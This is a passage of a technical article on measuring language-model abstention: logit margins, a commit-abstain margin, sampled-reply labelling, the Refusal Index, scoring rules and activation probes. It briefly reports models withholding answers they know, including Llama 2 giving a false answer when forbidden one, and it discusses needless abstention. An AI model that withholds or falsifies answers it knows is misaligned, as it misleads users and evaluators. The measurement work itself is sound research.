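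M = exp(log P(A)) + exp(log P(B))

Reporting M with the margin costs nothing beyond an addition and lets readers recover all three probabilities.

Averaging M over many questions can mislead. An average of 0.50 could come from a model that answers every question about half the time, or from one with an M of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest. The share of questions with M below a stated level, such as 0.5, would distinguish these two models.

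1 − M combines every outcome other than the two answers, so it can't distinguish a refusal from the exam letters that Guo and colleagues' forecasting models were about to write.

### A second margin, for answering against abstaining

One remedy is to compute two margins at the same position, one for true against false and another for answering against abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, define the second one. They divide the vocabulary into 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I", and a commitment set containing everything else. The commit-abstain margin is

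Δ = (highest logit in the commitment set) − (highest logit in the abstention set)

Δ is positive when the model leans towards answering and negative when it leans towards abstaining. It is in nats, like the margin between two single-token answers.

To build the list, they gave ten chat models 1,000 unanswerable questions and collected the first tokens of replies that matched common phrases for declining. Two people then checked each token along with the ten tokens that followed it. The main tests ran the same ten models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions, some answerable and some not.

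The sign of Δ matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time. By definition, the sign shows whether the most probable token is on the list, so a reply's first token nearly always predicted whether the reply would decline. Most mismatches were replies that started to answer and then declined. However, Nguyen and colleagues also labelled the full replies by matching phrases, so both the list and the check could have missed abstentions in unusual words.

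Δ ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of unanswerable questions.

A fixed list can cause answers to be counted as refusals and refusals as answers. "I think it's Canberra" is an answer that starts with a token on the list, and "The passage doesn't say" is a refusal that starts with one that isn't. The list may also fail on other models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and "As" is not among the 17 tokens. Δ would count most of that model's refusals as answers. Adding "As" would cause the opposite error. When Kazei made the model open with its usual refusal words on questions it had previously got wrong, only about a third of the replies ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer.

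Nguyen and colleagues tried three other lists of 8 to 36 tokens, and their findings about the model's internals barely changed. They don't report how well those lists predicted the full replies.

Taking the highest logit in each set also hides probability that is spread over several tokens. Suppose three abstention tokens have probabilities of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, and the most probable other token has 0.25. Δ is log(0.25 / 0.20), or +0.22 nats, so greedy decoding starts an answer. But 55% of sampled replies would start with an abstention token. A researcher studying sampled replies could add up the probabilities in each set before taking logarithms.

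Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoid lists of opening words by changing the training. They put a special marker before every training reply, one for refusals and another for answers, so the trained model predicts a marker before it writes anything else. The probability of the refusal marker directly measures abstention, and a developer can set the threshold above which the model declines. In their example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, and that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

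Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal markers for different kinds of request, such as unsafe or incomplete ones, which would separate some of the reasons that Δ combines. This method requires retraining, so the result describes the retrained model, not the original. A refusal marker doesn't guarantee that a refusal follows, and they still used another language model to judge the replies.

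### Labelled samples of full replies

Researchers can avoid relying on first tokens by reading whole replies. They sample many replies to the same prompt and label each one as true, false, abstaining, mixed, other or invalid. "Other" covers answers such as "Melbourne", and "invalid" covers malformed text.

The mixed label is for replies in which the model both declines and answers. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention, and their list of abstaining expressions includes a cautious answer with a disclaimer, given when the model detects a risk in the question. Such a reply may still contain the right answer. Without the mixed label, the researcher's instructions would determine whether it counted as an answer or an abstention.

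If k of n replies have some label, the estimated rate is p = k/n, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Thirty true answers in 100 replies give a rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 39%. The formula for this interval fails when the count is zero, because the interval then has zero width. The usual substitute is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n for n replies. A model that never abstains in 100 replies might therefore still abstain up to about 3% of the time.

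These intervals describe the model's behaviour at the sampling settings used. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens. Only samples drawn at temperature 1 are therefore comparable with option mass.

Sampling requires many replies. In one test in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 replies to each question to estimate how often a model refused it. At that rate, SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, would take 432,600 replies per model. If a model nearly always declines, few of those replies contain an answer, so the margin remains the better measure of which answer the model prefers.

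Most studies use a language model to label replies, and its mistakes can all bias the results in the same direction. Jain and colleagues labelled 150 replies by hand and found that their judge model agreed with them on about 91% under one test's rules and 95% under the other's. The judge made 13 mistakes in the first test, and in 12 of them it labelled a qualified answer as an answer when the rules classed it as a refusal. It therefore counted too few refusals, and a larger sample would not have fixed this.

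A hand-labelled sample makes it possible to correct for this. Let h be the share of real abstentions that the judge catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as abstentions. Then

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

If the judge correctly labels 90% of abstentions and mislabels 2% of other replies as abstentions, an observed abstention rate of 46% gives a corrected rate of (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 50%.

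The sample must be large enough to estimate h and f. Kazei used Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, and a much stronger model agreed with it on every reply in a sample of 30. By the rule of three, the two could still disagree on up to 10% of replies. Another model, which could search the web, labelled all 784 replies, and agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Asking the declined questions again

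A labelled abstention doesn't show whether the model lacked the answer or withheld it. Pan and colleagues' main method is relevant to this question and needs far fewer replies than repeated sampling. In the first pass, the prompt lets the model mark a question as unanswered. In the second, the model gets only the questions it declined and is told to answer every one.

The Refusal Index measures how well a model's refusals track its errors. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would be wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

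Two passes don't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers estimate the correlation from four counts: refused or answered, and right or wrong once the model has had to answer. They assume that each question has a hidden score for refusal and another for error, that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the model refuses or errs when the relevant score passes a threshold. They find the ρ that best fits the counts and convert it:

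Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Wrong when it answers | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in the first pass | 35 | 15 |
| Answered in the first pass | 15 | 35 |

The model refuses half of the questions and gets half of all questions wrong, so both thresholds sit at the middle of the distribution. The share of questions both refused and wrong is then 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Setting this share to 0.35 gives ρ = 0.59 and a Refusal Index of 0.57.

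The second pass also identifies the 15 questions that the model first refused and then answered correctly. The model may have withheld these answers the first time, but a single pass would have recorded them as 15 more cases of "I don't know".

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models. When they changed the prompt to make models refuse more or less often, the index varied much less than the other measures, such as accuracy on attempted questions. More accurate models were only slightly better at refusing the right questions. The maker of the model mattered more. Claude and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse.

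The method separates ignorance from withholding only roughly. A right answer in the second pass may be a lucky guess. This is less likely with short factual questions than with the true-or-false problems that Ling and colleagues asked again, where guessing gets half right. A wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance either, since a model can withhold the right answer by giving a false one, as Llama 2 did when Wang and colleagues forbade it to say "California".

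Pan and colleagues also count a refusal in the second pass as an error. That makes sense for their index, but it doesn't distinguish a model that keeps withholding an answer from one that can't produce it. A study of withholding should count repeated refusals separately. Pan and colleagues say that the index may not suit safety refusals, and that it needs a large set of questions and models that can follow both prompts.

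### A single score for right answers, wrong answers and abstention

Some evaluators want one number to compare models by. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes one and motivates it with two models that answer the same question. The right answer is C, and both models give it a probability of 40%:

| | A | B | C (right) | D | "I don't know" | Score |
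|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its doubt over wrong answers | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.188 |
| Puts most of its doubt on "I don't know" | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | +0.116 |

C is the most probable answer for both models, so both count as correct on an ordinary test. Burns's distributional correctness score separates them:

score = [r × P(right) − w × P(wrong)] × [1 − P("I don't know")]

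The weights r and w set the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones, and both default to 1. The first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188, and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116. A model that is always right scores 1, one that always abstains scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

With the default weights, and probabilities that sum to 1, the last factor equals P(right) + P(wrong), and the formula reduces to

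score = P(right)² − P(wrong)²

Squaring can give a model that makes mistakes a higher score than one that abstains instead, which conflicts with the aim of rewarding abstention over error. A model that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, while one that is right 20% of the time, never wrong, and otherwise abstains scores only 0.04. Under a simpler rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, both models average 0.20. The simpler rule also separates Burns's two examples, scoring them −0.19 and +0.19.

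People who want calibrated probabilities would object that this scoring rule is not proper. Under a proper rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting honest probabilities. Suppose a model's evidence supports A with 60% and B with 40%. Reporting those figures earns 0.04 on average, but reporting complete certainty in A earns 0.20. The score therefore rewards the kind of overconfidence that chat training tends to produce. Burns accepts that the rule is not proper but argues that calibration is the wrong goal here, because a factual question has one fixed answer and the purpose is to reward trustworthy behaviour.

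The weights are also debatable. Answering beats abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds w / (r + w), which is one half by default. A hospital might want a much heavier penalty for errors, while the maker of a general assistant might want to penalise needless abstention, which scores zero even when the model knows the answer. Burns leaves this choice to whoever deploys the model. But the formal definition requires r to be at least as large as w, which rules out thresholds above one half. Burns later contradicts this by recommending w = 3 and r = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.75.

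Burns scored six models on 12 benchmarks, using the listed answers and an added "I don't know". On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%. The number of options affects these results. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers scores 0.0625 − 0.5625 = −0.50, but over two answers it scores zero. On the two-option benchmarks COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, all six models scored close to zero or above it. The method also scores only one wording of "I don't know", so it misses refusals that are worded differently.

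### Separate signals inside the model

Measuring choice and abstention separately makes more sense if models compute them separately. Researchers test this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One set of classifiers used only the model's output confidence, meaning the average log-probability of its answer and how evenly it spread probability over the first token. Another set used the activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives the range of AUCs over the five models:

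| Information used | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable | Sound or false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Output confidence was a reasonable guide to whether an answer was right, but a poor one to whether the question had an answer. Wagner warns against taking the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 at face value, since using the wording of the questions alone gave 0.87. The last column is a fairer test because all of its questions came from the same Reddit forum. The activations still did better than output confidence there, but by less.

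The models made little use of this information on their own. Llama 3.1 8B never challenged a false premise when Wagner asked only the question. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones. Adding that instruction only where the probe suggested a false premise lowered the figures to 42% and 14%.

Wagner's results concern whether a question should be answered, not whether the model will answer it. Kazei studied the model's own refusals, using activations from just before the first token of the reply. The baseline for each probe was the best prediction from the question alone. On Kazei's 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat this baseline by 7.4 percentage points at distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. At predicting right answers, the gain was only 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

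Llama 3.2 3B had both signals. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, its probe for right answers beat the baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. About 83% of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation, so the probe was not just detecting refusals. Probes for refusal gained 18 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, but only 2.2 on Kazei's own questions. Kazei suggests that training explains the contrast between the models, since Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had confidently got wrong. Size doesn't explain it, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points for right answers on PopQA.

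Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations away from refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had refused. At the strongest setting, 77% of the replies became wrong answers and 17% were still refusals, so the push uncovered very little hidden knowledge. All 30 questions were about events after Qwen's training data ended, so it probably had little relevant knowledge to uncover. The test could turn out differently on questions that a model refuses for political or safety reasons.

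Abstention may involve more than one signal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies abstention in two small models in response to ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values. It finds an activation pattern that controls abstention in each case, and the three patterns only partly overlap. The judge in the experiment checked whether the models abstained but not whether their answers were correct, so the results don't show whether changing abstention also changes which answer a model chooses.

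Nguyen and colleagues provide further evidence that the first token's probabilities lose information. They identified the parts of each model that most affect Δ, typically about 5% of its components, and trained a small classifier on what those parts contributed. Its choice to answer or decline was correct 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ. It wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the sign of Δ.

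### One question, four measures

Suppose a researcher asks an invented chat model for the capital of Australia. At the start of the reply, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.06, "Sydney" 0.02, "The" 0.22, "I" 0.45 and "Sorry" 0.15. The remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over other tokens. The researcher takes all four measurements:

| Measure | Work needed | Result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin and option mass | One run of the model | m = 1.10 nats, M = 0.08 | "Canberra" is three times as likely as "Sydney", but few replies open with either |
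| Commit-abstain margin | The same run and a token list | Δ = −0.72 nats | The most probable opening usually starts an abstention |
| Labelled replies | 100 replies and a checked judge | 30 true, 6 false, 52 abstaining, 8 mixed, 3 other, 1 invalid | The model gives a clear answer far more often than M suggests |
| Second pass | 52 more replies | 39 true, 5 false, 8 abstaining | The model can usually give the answer when told to |

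The option mass of 0.08 is well below the 36% of replies that clearly name one of the two cities, because it leaves out replies such as "The capital is Canberra". The commit-abstain margin correctly identifies abstention as the most common outcome, but it can't show that nearly a third of the replies are true. The labelled replies show how often each outcome occurs, with an interval of 42% to 62% for abstention.

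For the second pass, the researcher asks the question 52 more times, once for each abstention, and instructs the model always to answer. The model answers "Canberra" 39 times, which is strong evidence of withholding. A Refusal Index requires many questions, so it can't be calculated here. Burns's score, with mixed and invalid replies counted as neither right nor wrong, is (0.30 − 0.09) × 0.48, or 0.10. It would be the same if the second pass had produced no right answers.
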